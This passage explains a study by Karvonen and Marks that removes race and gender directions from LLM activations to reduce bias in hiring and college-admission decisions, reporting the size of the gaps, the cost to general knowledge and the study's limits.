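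The researchers then changed the models' activations, the lists of numbers that an LLM calculates as it processes text. Using a separate set of made-up decisions, they found the average difference between activations for Black and white people. This gives a direction $u$ that represents race, and a midpoint $b$ between the two groups. They adjusted each activation $v$ as follows:

$$v' = v - \left(\langle v,u\rangle - b\right)u$$

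The term $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the activation's position along the race direction. The formula moves that position to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender.

In the college test and a test of highly selective hiring, the gaps had been as large as 7.6 points, and the adjustment typically reduced them to below 2.5. The race direction came from data with no connection to the alumni groups, so the reduction is good evidence that the models were partly using college as a proxy for race. It isn't conclusive, as the researchers acknowledge, because the direction could also represent other things the models associate with race, and the adjustment would remove those too.

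The adjustment also reduced scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The study covered only Black and white applicants and two genders, and most of its prompts lacked a detailed job description. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) examines a different internal method for medical models, sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features that researchers can try to interpret.

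All such methods need access to the model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could adjust only the four open models they tested. They had to rely on swaps and written reasoning for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.
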